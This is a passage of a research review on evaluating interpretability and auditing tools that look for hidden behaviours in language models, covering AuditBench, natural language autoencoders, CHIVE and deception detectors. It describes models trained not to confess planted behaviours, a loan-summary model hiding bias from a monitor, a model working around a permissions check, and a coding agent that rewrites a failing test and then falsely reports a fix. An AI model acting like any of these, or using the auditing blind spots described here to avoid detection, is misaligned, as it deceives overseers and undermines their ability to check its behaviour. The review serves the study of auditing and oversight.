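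The SAE suggested a topic that the agent hadn't thought to raise, which is what an auditor would want from an SAE. But the agent did better on the same model with other tools, succeeding in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles and in 15 of 16 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion.

Sheshadri and colleagues had also used this model to develop their tools. They tuned the tools, including the filter that selects which SAE features the agent sees, on 12 of the 56 models. These 12 covered six behaviours, including opposition to AI regulation. All 12 had supervised training against confession, as did the easiest models, where white-box tools helped most. Some of the white-box gain may therefore come from tuning, and separate results for the other eight behaviours would be useful.

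No white-box tool helped with the model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Two versions of this model had supervised training not to confess. Using scaffolded user sampling, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on the other. When the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different AI companies.

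Scoring a run as a success if any of ten guesses is right also makes the task easier than a real audit, where nobody would tell the auditor which guess to believe. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the success rate doesn't show how often an agent would accuse a harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that did include harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and didn't flag either of the two harmless ones. Five models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but any auditing game could include harmless models.

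### Why useful evidence doesn't always help the agent

Full investigations take a lot of computing, so Sheshadri and colleagues used two quicker tests to develop their tools. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads a tool's output and makes ten guesses at the hidden behaviour without talking to the target. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is told the hidden behaviour and judges whether each piece of output is strong evidence for it. The second test is easier to pass because a clue is much easier to recognise when you know the answer.

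Tools that did well on these tests often failed to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

One reason a tool may not help is that agents use it too little or use it badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. Scaffolded text completion reliably revealed some behaviours in the models trained on documents, but agents with the plain version found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. Agents with prefilling often supplied words that the target would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helps because the software chooses varied prompts for the agent.

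Another cause is misleading output, which draws the agent away from better questions. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with only chat. In half of these runs, they asked about ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents with only chat almost never raised. Honesty steering did more damage because it often produced confessions to faults the model didn't have. The agent saw that the steered and ordinary answers differed and investigated the false confession.

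The third cause is that an agent can see the right evidence and still not work out what it means. One target writes programs that pass a set of tests by storing the expected answers instead of solving the problem. An SAE feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications" was a direct clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and didn't check for stored answers. Agents also misread black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described another target's growing enthusiasm over a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

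There can be a large gap between how often a tool reveals hidden behaviour and how often an agent using it succeeds. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues retrained a language model into hundreds of versions, each with a known behaviour. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of added weights, to make any of these versions describe what it had learned. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 AuditBench models (89%) correctly described their hidden behaviour at least once. An agent using the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs.

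In the same comparison, the next-best tool reached 53% and the best white-box tool 44%. These April 2026 figures probably predate the corrected KTO models, so they may not be comparable with the 58.0% for scaffolded text completion.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a public copy of the model with the reward-model objective. Across 100 questions, the model's answers identified 16 of its 52 biases, compared with 2 without the adapter, but never the objective behind them. An audit tool can therefore help an auditor find a model's unwanted behaviours without revealing their cause.

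### Finding a planted cause with natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the original reward-model game to test whether natural language autoencoders (NLAs) could reveal that cause. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text, without the fictional Oxford documents. But the NLA started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the documents. The same would be true in an audit of a real model.

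The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers picked because it didn't know about the published game. They gave it different combinations of conversation, SAEs, NLAs and training-data search. To win, its report had to show that the target knew of its habits as documented biases of reward models. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, using rules that two researchers had adjusted until its verdicts matched theirs on 22 reports.

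Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target model to show an odd habit, such as adding chocolate to a recipe. It then ran the NLA on the answer and found descriptions that referred to known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, and it didn't reliably help agents win in any configuration.

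This is better evidence for NLAs than a high reconstruction score, because the agents had to carry out the whole investigation themselves. It also removes the objection that the tool was only searching the training data. But agents with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time, so the uplift is small in absolute terms.

The choice of layer is a bigger concern. The researchers trained the NLA on activations from just before the middle of the network because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. NLAs trained on activations from two thirds of the way through, the depth Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used in their main evaluations, often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor who used that depth would probably have missed the cause, and a real audit would have no earlier study of the same hidden objective to suggest a better layer.

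NLAs helped less when the agent could search for the answer. They raised the win rate for agents with all the training data, but were almost a distraction for agents with only the data from the first training stage, which quickly searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study. These agents did better than those with all the data, because agents with all the data mostly searched the part from the second stage. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. They mainly helped agents connect behaviours they had already seen to a common cause.

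### What 896 runs can show

The 896 runs behind chat's 35.5% success rate aren't independent, so the usual calculation of its 95% margin of error, which gives about 3 points, isn't valid. The agent investigated each model 16 times, and each behaviour appears in four models. With chat alone, the agent found one behaviour, withholding information from users who might harm animals, in 60 of 64 runs, but found another, deferring to users who are wrong, in only 17. Repeating the runs for either behaviour would mostly give the same result.

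For someone who wants to know which tool works best on these 56 models, 896 runs are plenty. An auditor wants to know whether a tool would help with some other behaviour, and the sample for that question is closer to 14. A better calculation finds the tool's uplift on each behaviour, averages the 14 uplifts, and uses

margin of error = 2.16 × *s* / √14

where *s* is the standard deviation of the uplifts and 2.16 is the multiplier for a 95% interval with 14 values.

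The two calculations can lead to different conclusions. The agent scored 4.6 points lower with Petri than with chat alone. If all the runs were independent, the margin would be 4.4 points, and Petri would appear to make the agent worse. But Petri raised success on deferring to users from 17 to 41 of 64 runs, a gain of 37.5 points, and lowered it on animal welfare from 60 to 37, a loss of about 36. Even if its uplift on the other 12 behaviours were identical, *s* would be 14.6 points and the margin 8.4. Petri's average effect on behaviours like these could therefore be between a loss of 13 points and a gain of 4.

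The 22.5-point lead of scaffolded text completion over chat is much more robust, and would stop being significant only if *s* were above 39 points. The white-box tools' average gain of 6.7 points on the easiest models would stop being significant if *s* were above about 12. About 1.8 of those 6.7 points come from two tools, SAEs and activation oracles, on the model that opposes AI regulation. A different set of 14 behaviours could easily have given a smaller gain, or none.

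Testing many tools adds the problem of multiple comparisons. Comparing each of AuditBench's 12 tools with chat alone on four kinds of model would give 48 comparisons, so two or three could look significant at the 0.05 level by chance.

More runs on the same models would do little to reduce this uncertainty, so a better benchmark needs more behaviours. For example, if *s* were 15 points, a measured uplift of 5 points would be significant only with about 37 or more behaviours. The NLA experiment used a single target model, so extra runs can make the win rate for that model more precise but can't show how often NLAs would help with others.

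### Would a stronger investigator close the gap?

Claude Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the models an AI company could use for a real audit. Sheshadri and colleagues think the advantage of scaffolding may shrink as agents improve. This seems likely where the agent, rather than the tool, caused the failure. A better agent would probably use the text completion tool more often, and might realise that a feature about input and output formats is a reason to test for stored answers.

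But a stronger agent would also do better with chat alone, so a tool could help it less even if it finds the tool easier to use. Suppose a tool raises a weak agent's success rate from 35% to 45% and a strong agent's from 65% to 67%. The uplift is 10 points for the weak agent but only 2 for the strong one.

A stronger agent also can't fix a tool's bad output. It might learn to ignore the false confessions produced by honesty steering, but that would only bring it back to the success rate for chat. The NLA experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the SAE still didn't help because it had no feature for the hidden cause.

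The best evidence on stronger models comes from *Would This Change Your Answer?* by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026). They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour, which nobody had planted. They tested activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs because each had helped in earlier auditing games. None made the predictions more accurate than reading the transcript alone, even after manual and automated attempts to use the tools better.

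Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But auditors could normally see both in the transcript already, and the output almost never indicated that one caused the other. When the output lacks that causal link, auditors can't find it there by getting better at reading the output.

The task was narrower than an audit, though. Opus 4.8 could make only five calls to a tool, and it couldn't question the target or decide what to investigate. In AuditBench, SAEs helped by suggesting a topic for further questions, which Opus 4.8 couldn't ask in this experiment.

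To test directly whether a tool's benefit depends on the investigator, researchers would run AuditBench with investigators of different strengths, with and without each tool, under the same query and compute limits. Until then, an AuditBench result is best read as the uplift a tool gives Claude Haiku 4.5. A team that plans to use a stronger agent could first run a smaller version of this test on some of the published models. It should cover many different behaviours rather than repeat runs on a few.

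## Choosing target models that resemble real audits

Most targets in auditing games get their hidden behaviour from brief extra training on a single topic. Real problems are more likely to develop over long training on varied data. If a tool finds planted behaviours only because the extra training leaves an obvious mark, its success is weak evidence that it will work in a real audit. Researchers have checked for this by planting the same behaviour in several ways and by testing the tools on behaviours that nobody planted.

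### Traces of narrow training

A model with a deliberately planted behaviour is known as a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 model organisms with the same models before the extra training. They ran 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through both versions of each model and recorded activations halfway through the network. For each of the first five tokens, they then computed

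average difference = mean of (activation after training − activation before training)

The average differences had clear content, even though a model that had only learned some false facts about baking shouldn't process random web text very differently. The team turned the differences into words with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a simple repetition prompt and records the word the model produces next. Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of Patchscope's top 20 words were relevant to the training topic. The team also steered the models by adding the average difference to their activations as they generated text. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. When it was steered and prompted for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

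An agent based on GPT-5 received these outputs and could also send five prompts to each version of the model. It identified at least the broad topic of the training for 91% of the organisms, and for 82% when it couldn't send any prompts. An agent with 50 prompts but without the outputs did so for 39%.

This is a very large improvement for a white-box tool, but Minder and colleagues treat it as a warning about the targets. When they applied the same method to ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, they found little or no trace of the training. Narrow training left traces strong enough that the agent did about as well even in a harder comparison. In that comparison, the "before" model had not yet had any chat training, so the differences also included everything the model had learned from chat training.

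They attribute the trace to overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can predict the documents better by representing "cake" whatever the input. To test this, they replaced only the part of the trained model's activations that lay along the average difference, using its value from the original model. Predictions of the training documents got worse, so the trace had been helping the model predict them. Predictions of ordinary web text improved for two of the three models tested. For the third, Gemma 3 1B, these predictions got slightly worse, but replacing other directions in that model worsened them by a similar amount.

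Overfitting also explains why mixing in unrelated data weakens the traces. A permanent "cake" signal hurts predictions of texts about anything else, so when training includes such texts, the model does better by representing cake only where it is relevant. The team mixed up to 80,000 web texts into 40,000 documents about a false fact. Adding one web text for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the topic.

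The mixed models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Some of the drop in readability may therefore be because the behaviour is weaker rather than better hidden.

### The same behaviour planted in seven ways

*The Model Organism Lottery* separates the two by comparing models that show a behaviour about equally often. The team planted three harmless behaviours in two small language models of about a billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. The behaviours were favouring Italian food, bringing up submarines in any discussion of military matters, and giving false advice about baking cakes, such as using a 450°F oven.

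The team used three basic kinds of training, which were training on example conversations, training on documents, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows the model pairs of answers and trains it to prefer one. It used each kind with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, which makes six methods. For the seventh, integrated DPO, it repeated a stage of OLMo's original training on about 378,000 pairs of answers, with the planted behaviour in less than 2.5% of them. This is the most realistic of the seven, since a real model could easily pick up a habit from a small flaw in a large dataset.

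This produced 61 models, including repeats with different training data. The team adjusted the amount of training until models with the same behaviour showed it at similar rates, nearly all within 6 percentage points of the integrated version. It then made 96 more models by distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" that already has the behaviour. Teacher and student always came from different model families, and some teachers showed the behaviour only because of an instruction in their prompt.

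The four main tools were activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens is a version of the logit lens that corrects for differences in how layers represent information. In the main tests, all four tools used the difference between the model and an earlier version of it. The table shows the logit lens results for the OLMo models that bring up submarines. The score is the total probability that the lens gives to relevant words among its top 100.

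| How the model learned the behaviour | How often it shows it | Score at the last layer | Score one layer earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.034 | 0.012 |
| DPO with unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.095 | 0.073 |
| DPO alone | 74.9% | 0.208 | 0.101 |
| Conversations with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.162 | 0.008 |
| Conversations alone | 75.2% | 0.687 | 0.003 |

At the last layer, the highest score is 20 times the lowest, and the model that mentions submarines most often scores lowest. One layer earlier, the model trained only on conversations drops from first place to last. A researcher who tested the logit lens on just one of these models, at one layer, could have concluded that it works very well or hardly at all.

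The ranking of training methods also changed with the behaviour, the tool and the base model. The order of the training data mattered much less, though the team tested this only on the cake models.

Integrated DPO models were usually among the hardest to read, though the logit lens did comparatively well on the one that favours Italian food. An investigator using activation oracles identified the behaviour in 41.1% of attempts across all directly trained models, but in only 10.8% on integrated DPO models. The rate averaged 16.3% on students of trained teachers and was lowest, at 5.6%, on students whose teachers had learned the behaviour through DPO. The team suggests that training data written to plant a behaviour has an unnatural style, which makes the resulting model easier to read. A student learns from the teacher's ordinary answers and doesn't pick up that style.

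SAEs did too badly to be included in the main comparison. On prompts unrelated to the behaviour, only one of 12 Gemma models produced more relevant features than the team's estimate of noise (0.062 versus 0.057).

Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make these models harder to read. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo models, it lowered the score substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and made little difference in four. This appears to contradict Minder and colleagues, but keeping the behaviour equally strong in these models sometimes took more training on it when unrelated data was mixed in. For the cake model, DPO with unrelated data used about 6,750 cake examples, compared with about 2,700 for DPO alone. The extra examples may restore some of the trace that mixing removes. Another difference is that Minder and colleagues tested mixing only on false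 facts learned from documents. For now, mixing is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee a realistic target.

The tools generally did worse without an earlier version of the model to compare it with. A developer usually has one, but an outside auditor may not.

All of these models are tiny by current standards, and a fondness for submarines isn't much like a hidden aim. Still, the results suggest that benchmark designers should plant each behaviour by several methods, include distilled or integrated models, and report how often each model shows the behaviour. AuditBench varies the training method but does not match the strength of the behaviour across models, so differences in strength could explain some of the differences between them.

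### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues avoided planting altogether. Their finding that three activation-reading tools didn't help Claude Opus 4.8 comes from a method called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which finds odd behaviours in existing models and tests what causes them:

1. The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
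2. An AI investigator reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviours that appear in at least 30% of the answers to a prompt.
3. The investigator edits the prompt to test possible causes, and the target answers each edited version another 30 times. A separate model counts how often the behaviour appears, using the same yes-or-no question throughout.
4. A judge checks how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

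In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. With the values 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the parameters to a and b and changed nothing else, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 answers.

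Other edits ruled out competing explanations:

| Change to the prompt | Answers with the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| Rename the parameters "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs | 43% |
| Rename the parameters "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 3% |

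Evidently, only the names in the script that suggest an upper and lower limit mattered. An investigation like this costs about $2 in fees for the investigator.

The explanations may be partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues scored the tools only on the measured results. They turned the experiments into claims that an edit would change how often a behaviour appears by at least 30 percentage points. They kept a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false if it was at most 15. The false claims were still plausible, because the investigator had thought those edits worth testing.

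A predictor read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions it could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. These are the AUC scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma:

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
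| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No predictor did better with a tool than with the transcript alone, and NLAs made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools didn't help with a second target, Qwen3-8B, either, whether or not it wrote out its reasoning. The researchers had arrived at the 1,294 claims by removing any that had a vague cause, an edit that changed several things at once, or a result that didn't repeat. The conclusion was the same when they used all 4,433 claims.

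### What the tools reported

An NLA describes what an activation represents, which differs from describing what the model would do if the prompt changed. Karvonen and colleagues took 479 true claims and looked for descriptions that explicitly linked the two. They found one for only 3 claims (0.6%) among the tokens the predictor had chosen to examine. Checking every token in the conversations raised the figure only to 1.2%.

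Weaker clues were more common. The NLA output contained some support for the proposed link for 47% of true claims, but also for 30% of false ones. These clues alone predicted the right answer with an AUC of 0.60. Adding them to the predictions made from the transcript raised the AUC by 0.001, so they were almost entirely redundant with the transcript.

The tools did affect Opus's answers. NLA output changed its answer on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, usually to say that the edit wouldn't matter. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. When the output didn't mention a link, Opus may have taken that as evidence that there was none.

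The NLA descriptions helped the predictor in some cases and misled it in others. In one case, Gemma misread a piece of code as a trick to stop a compiler from optimising it. The NLA descriptions repeated this idea throughout the explanation and never mentioned the surrounding code, which helped the predictor see that Gemma would make the same mistake without that code. In another case, a user asked what goals video streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing the default stopped it from looking up that channel. Without the NLA descriptions, the predictor noticed the default and answered correctly. With them, it accepted the wrong explanation, because the descriptions were about giving examples of famous streamers and xqc is one.

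Planted behaviours are easier for these tools because they often involve a concept unrelated to the conversation. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, the word can show up in its activations when nothing in the conversation mentions it, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong. In the randomNum case, the cause was two ordinary words in the prompt, and the auditor needed to know which of the many things in the prompt mattered.

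The transcript can also mislead an auditor, even when it includes the model's reasoning. Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. The show was also first on the list, and moving it to the end cut that number to 4. When an auditor can run this kind of experiment, neither the tools nor the model's reasoning can replace it.

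### Generating hypotheses and choosing between them

One defence of these tools is that auditors mainly need ideas. An NLA that is often wrong can still suggest a cause nobody had considered, and the auditor can check it by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs this way and give four examples in which NLAs helped explain a strange behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues checked whether those explanations could be found without an NLA. They described each behaviour without its cause and asked two older Claude models for their five best guesses at the cause, ten times per model. Both models' training data ended before the NLA paper came out, so they couldn't have memorised the answers. The last two columns show how often the published cause was among the first three guesses.

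| Behaviour | Cause suggested by the NLA | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering an English prompt in Russian | Training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers | 10/10 | 6/10 |
| Giving the right answer when a calculator tool returned a wrong one | The model had worked out the answer itself | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Completing a rhyming couplet | The model had planned the rhyme in advance | 8/10 | 10/10 |
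| Repeating a wrong answer after reasoning to the right one | The model had memorised a wrong answer in training | 10/10 | 10/10 |

This is a good reason to ask a language model for ideas before using an NLA. But there are only four cases, and the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so they could have given hints unintentionally. Any suggested cause also still needs testing, whether it is one of five from a language model or the only one from an NLA.

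Karvonen and colleagues expect a frontier model to propose a roughly correct explanation for nearly any unexpected behaviour within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, auditors will usually have plenty of hypotheses and will need help choosing between them, which is what CHIVE tests. Auditors also start with some common suspicions, such as that the model knows it is being tested.

The argument is weaker when nobody has noticed the behaviour yet, because the auditor has no description of the problem to prompt good guesses. SAEs helped with the AuditBench model that opposes AI regulation because they suggested a topic the agent hadn't raised. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools can be useful for this, and for scanning many conversations for something odd. CHIVE doesn't measure either use, so its result doesn't rule them out.

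### Limits of the CHIVE result

The predictors could read the target's activations but couldn't change them or edit the prompt. Without this rule, a predictor could have run the experiment instead of predicting its outcome. But the rule also excludes steering and any other method that intervenes on the model, so the result doesn't apply to them. No one knows what a perfect score would be, since some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so Karvonen and colleagues compare each tool with the transcript instead.

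All the tools in the study read activations. The information about causes may instead be in the model's weights, or in the activations in a form the tools don't yet extract. CHIVE's data could help with that. When Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict how prompt edits would change their own behaviour, both did about as well as Opus 4.8 did from reading the transcript. In a separate test, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each predicted the other's behaviour as well as its own after the same training, so they don't seem to have used private knowledge of themselves.

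CHIVE's most important limit is that it only covers behaviours that a prompt edit can explain. Anyone who can run the target model can test those directly, without an interpretability tool. The tools are most useful where no such test exists. For example, an auditor may suspect that a model behaved well because it thought it was being tested, although it never wrote this down. The auditor can't easily test this, because it is hard to remove that belief from the model without changing other things too.

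Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, discuss what this means for the company's safety reports. The behaviours in those reports, such as writing code to fool a grader, tend to be more sophisticated than the ones CHIVE finds, and the model may represent them more clearly. The reports also often make claims about what a model believed rather than what caused its behaviour.

But these two kinds of claim are hard to distinguish. According to one report, a model that worked around a permissions check considered the workaround legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it considered the workaround illegitimate, which is a causal claim. They say such claims should count only as "suggestive evidence". They also note that most case studies in the reports don't compare the tool's findings with what someone could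 have learned from the transcript alone. That comparison is easy to add, and any audit that relies on these tools should include it.

### Why labels for deception are hard to get

To test a deception detector, researchers need examples in which they know whether the model was being deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that such examples don't yet exist for the kind of deception that matters most. They call this strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false in order to bring about some outcome. To label an example of it, researchers must know the model's beliefs and goals, which its words alone may not reveal.

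A model's false statement may be closer to a reflex, like an opossum playing dead, than to a poker player's bluff, which is meant to change what an opponent believes. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. The model may have planned to hide its bias, or it may have picked up a habit of writing harsher summaries for some groups. A detector that works on one of these may fail on the other, so a test that mixes them could be misleading.

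The model may also think it is writing fiction, in which case a false answer would not be deception. In one prompt from MASK, a public test of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent whom the president is questioning about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also wrote stage directions for itself, such as snapping to attention. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written prompts like these, it often named an AI safety researcher, an answer it rarely gave for prompts from real applications. They acknowledge that the question itself may have made Gemini suspicious.

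Or the prompt may have changed what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. A researcher who knows the model is Gemini might label this a lie, but the model may have believed it.

Researchers who plant deception by extra training still face this problem. Training a model on examples of lying changes what it does, but may teach it only to lie by reflex. Training on documents can sometimes give a model a false belief, but researchers still have to test for that belief as they would in any other model. If they also train the model to hide the belief, they can no longer check by asking. They can instead choose beliefs that affect behaviour in other ways. For instance, a model that secretly believes the user is a woman may give different advice.

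Labels taken from a model's written reasoning are more reliable when the model states a plan to deceive. But every example labelled this way contains such a statement, so a detector could score perfectly just by recognising them. It might then miss a model that deceives without writing down its plan, which is a growing concern as models do more of their reasoning unseen.

A detector trained on simple lies may also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they argue that nobody can confirm it without labelled examples of strategic deception, and a developer would want good evidence before delaying a release because of an alarm.

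Experiments like CHIVE's can help distinguish a reflex from a strategy. If a model misleads only when its listener seems likely to believe it, that is some evidence of strategy. But each edit to the prompt may also change what the model believes or make the scene look more like fiction, so one experiment is rarely enough to tell the two apart.

Agents offer firmer evidence because their actions can contradict what they say. Suppose a coding agent rewrites a failing test so that it passes, then reports that it has fixed the bug. Researchers can use the log to label the report as false without deciding what the agent intended. Smith and colleagues suspect that much of this behaviour is closer to reflex than to strategy, but they still consider it a useful target because it does harm and a detector can't easily score well on it by accident.

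## Measuring whether a benchmark predicts usefulness

Most people will choose an interpretability tool by its benchmark score instead of running an auditing game first. This is reasonable if tools with higher scores also help investigators more. Psychologists call this predictive validity. To test it for a university entrance exam, they compare applicants' marks with their later grades, and researchers can test a benchmark in much the same way.

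Researchers first score many tools on the benchmark. They then measure how much each tool improves investigators' results on the real task, using the same investigators and query budget for every tool and target models that nobody used to develop the benchmark. Finally, they check whether the tools rank in the same order on both measures.

### Comparing two orders

Kendall's tau (τ) measures how well two orders agree. For every pair of tools, check whether both orders put the same tool first. Then

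τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and 0 on average for unrelated ones.

Suppose a benchmark ranks five tools A, B, C, D, E, and their order by uplift is B, A, E, C, D. The two rankings order three of the ten pairs differently (A and B, C and E, D and E) and the other seven the same way, so τ = (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4. If you pick two of these tools at random, the benchmark ranks the one with more uplift higher 70% of the time.

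A τ of 0.4 across five tools is weak evidence that the benchmark predicts uplift. Of the 120 possible orders, 1 matches the benchmark on every pair, 4 disagree with it on one pair, 9 on two and 15 on three. So 29 orders agree with the benchmark at least as well as the observed one does, and a benchmark unrelated to uplift would look this good about a quarter of the time. That chance falls below 5% only if the two orders disagree on at most one pair. With about 15 tools, a τ of 0.4 would be unlikely to arise by chance. The tools should also be of different kinds, since 15 versions of one SAE would mostly repeat the same result.

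τ ignores the size of the differences in uplift. The benchmark ranks A first, but A comes second by uplift, behind B. If B adds 12 percentage points and A adds 11, someone who chooses A loses only 1 point of uplift, but if A adds only 1, they lose 11. τ could also be 1 when all five tools make investigators worse, in which case it would be best to use none of them. A study of a benchmark should therefore include "no tool" in the uplift ranking and report how much uplift someone would lose by following the benchmark.

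### Do SAEs with clearer features steer better?

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu et al., 2025) compared two rankings of 90 SAEs, which covered three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. One ranking used automated interpretability scores, averaged over 100 random features of each SAE. The other used AxBench's steering score for the same kind of features.

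The overall τ was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the better interpretability score was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs. The agreement depended heavily on how many features the SAEs used at a time:

| Active features (approximate) | τ |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

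Each row covers only 15 SAEs, and only the 0.54 is clearly better than chance. The SAEs also come from three language models, so some of the agreement may reflect differences between the models rather than between the SAE designs.

This is weak predictive validity, even with usefulness defined generously as success at steering. Steering is itself a benchmark task, scored here by a language model, and nobody used these SAEs to investigate anything.

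### Why the correlation disappeared

Wang and colleagues then looked for the features that steer best. They amplified one feature at a time after the words "From my experience," and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its next word. Keeping only features with large effects more than doubled the average steering score on all three models, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B. They report that after this selection, the link between interpretability and steering score vanished (τ = −0.069).

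This kind of result can occur when a comparison covers only a narrow range. Height helps in basketball, but it is a poor predictor of which professionals score most, because nearly all of them are tall. Similarly, a benchmark could separate good SAE features from bad ones but fail to rank the best ones accurately.

That isn't quite what happened here, because the calculation still included all 90 SAEs. What changed was the outcome. Instead of the steering score after selection, Wang and colleagues used each SAE's percentage gain over its own earlier score. Here are two made-up SAEs:

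| | Interpretability | Steering before | Steering after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First SAE | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 200% |
| Second SAE | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 100% |

The more interpretable SAE steers better both before and after selection, but its percentage gain is smaller. Interpretability could therefore predict the final steering scores quite well even if its τ with the gains is near zero. The interpretability score was also still based on 100 random features, not the selected ones. Supporting the claim about the best steering features would require scoring the interpretability of those features and comparing it with how well they steer.

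A narrowed range would matter a great deal in that test. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the collection of tests that supplied the interpretability score. For four very different SAEs, the benchmark's scores produced broadly similar rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. For four similar ones, the correlation was 0.08. Chanin trained each of the four similar variants three times from different random seeds, and on several scores a different variant ranked first with each seed. Only 7 of 34 scores separated the variants better than chance.

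Chanin scored the same SAE five times and found that two automated interpretability scores, each from a single run, must differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be more than noise. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that choices in the scoring procedure account for most of the variation in such scores. For instance, using a smaller language model as the scorer can lower them. More seriously, two other SAEBench scores fell as training went on at one of their settings, so they would rank a barely trained SAE above a finished one.

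Developers mostly use these scores to choose between similar SAEs, which is where the scores are worst at predicting usefulness. Noise can explain the low correlation among similar tools, but the scores are still a poor basis for that choice.

### Benchmark scores and the people who use explanations

Steering scores don't measure how well an investigator does with a method's help. Nguyen and colleagues, whose participants judged a classifier's labels with and without heatmaps, also checked whether benchmark scores predicted the participants' accuracy. They scored each heatmap by how well it matched a box that a person had drawn around the object. The correlation between these scores and accuracy was at most 0.22 for GradCAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for GradCAM on dog breeds and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets.

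This analysis compares individual heatmaps from one method, so it doesn't show whether a method with a better average score helps people more. The team also had to leave out every image the classifier got wrong, where an explanation would be most valuable, because the boxes mark the true object.

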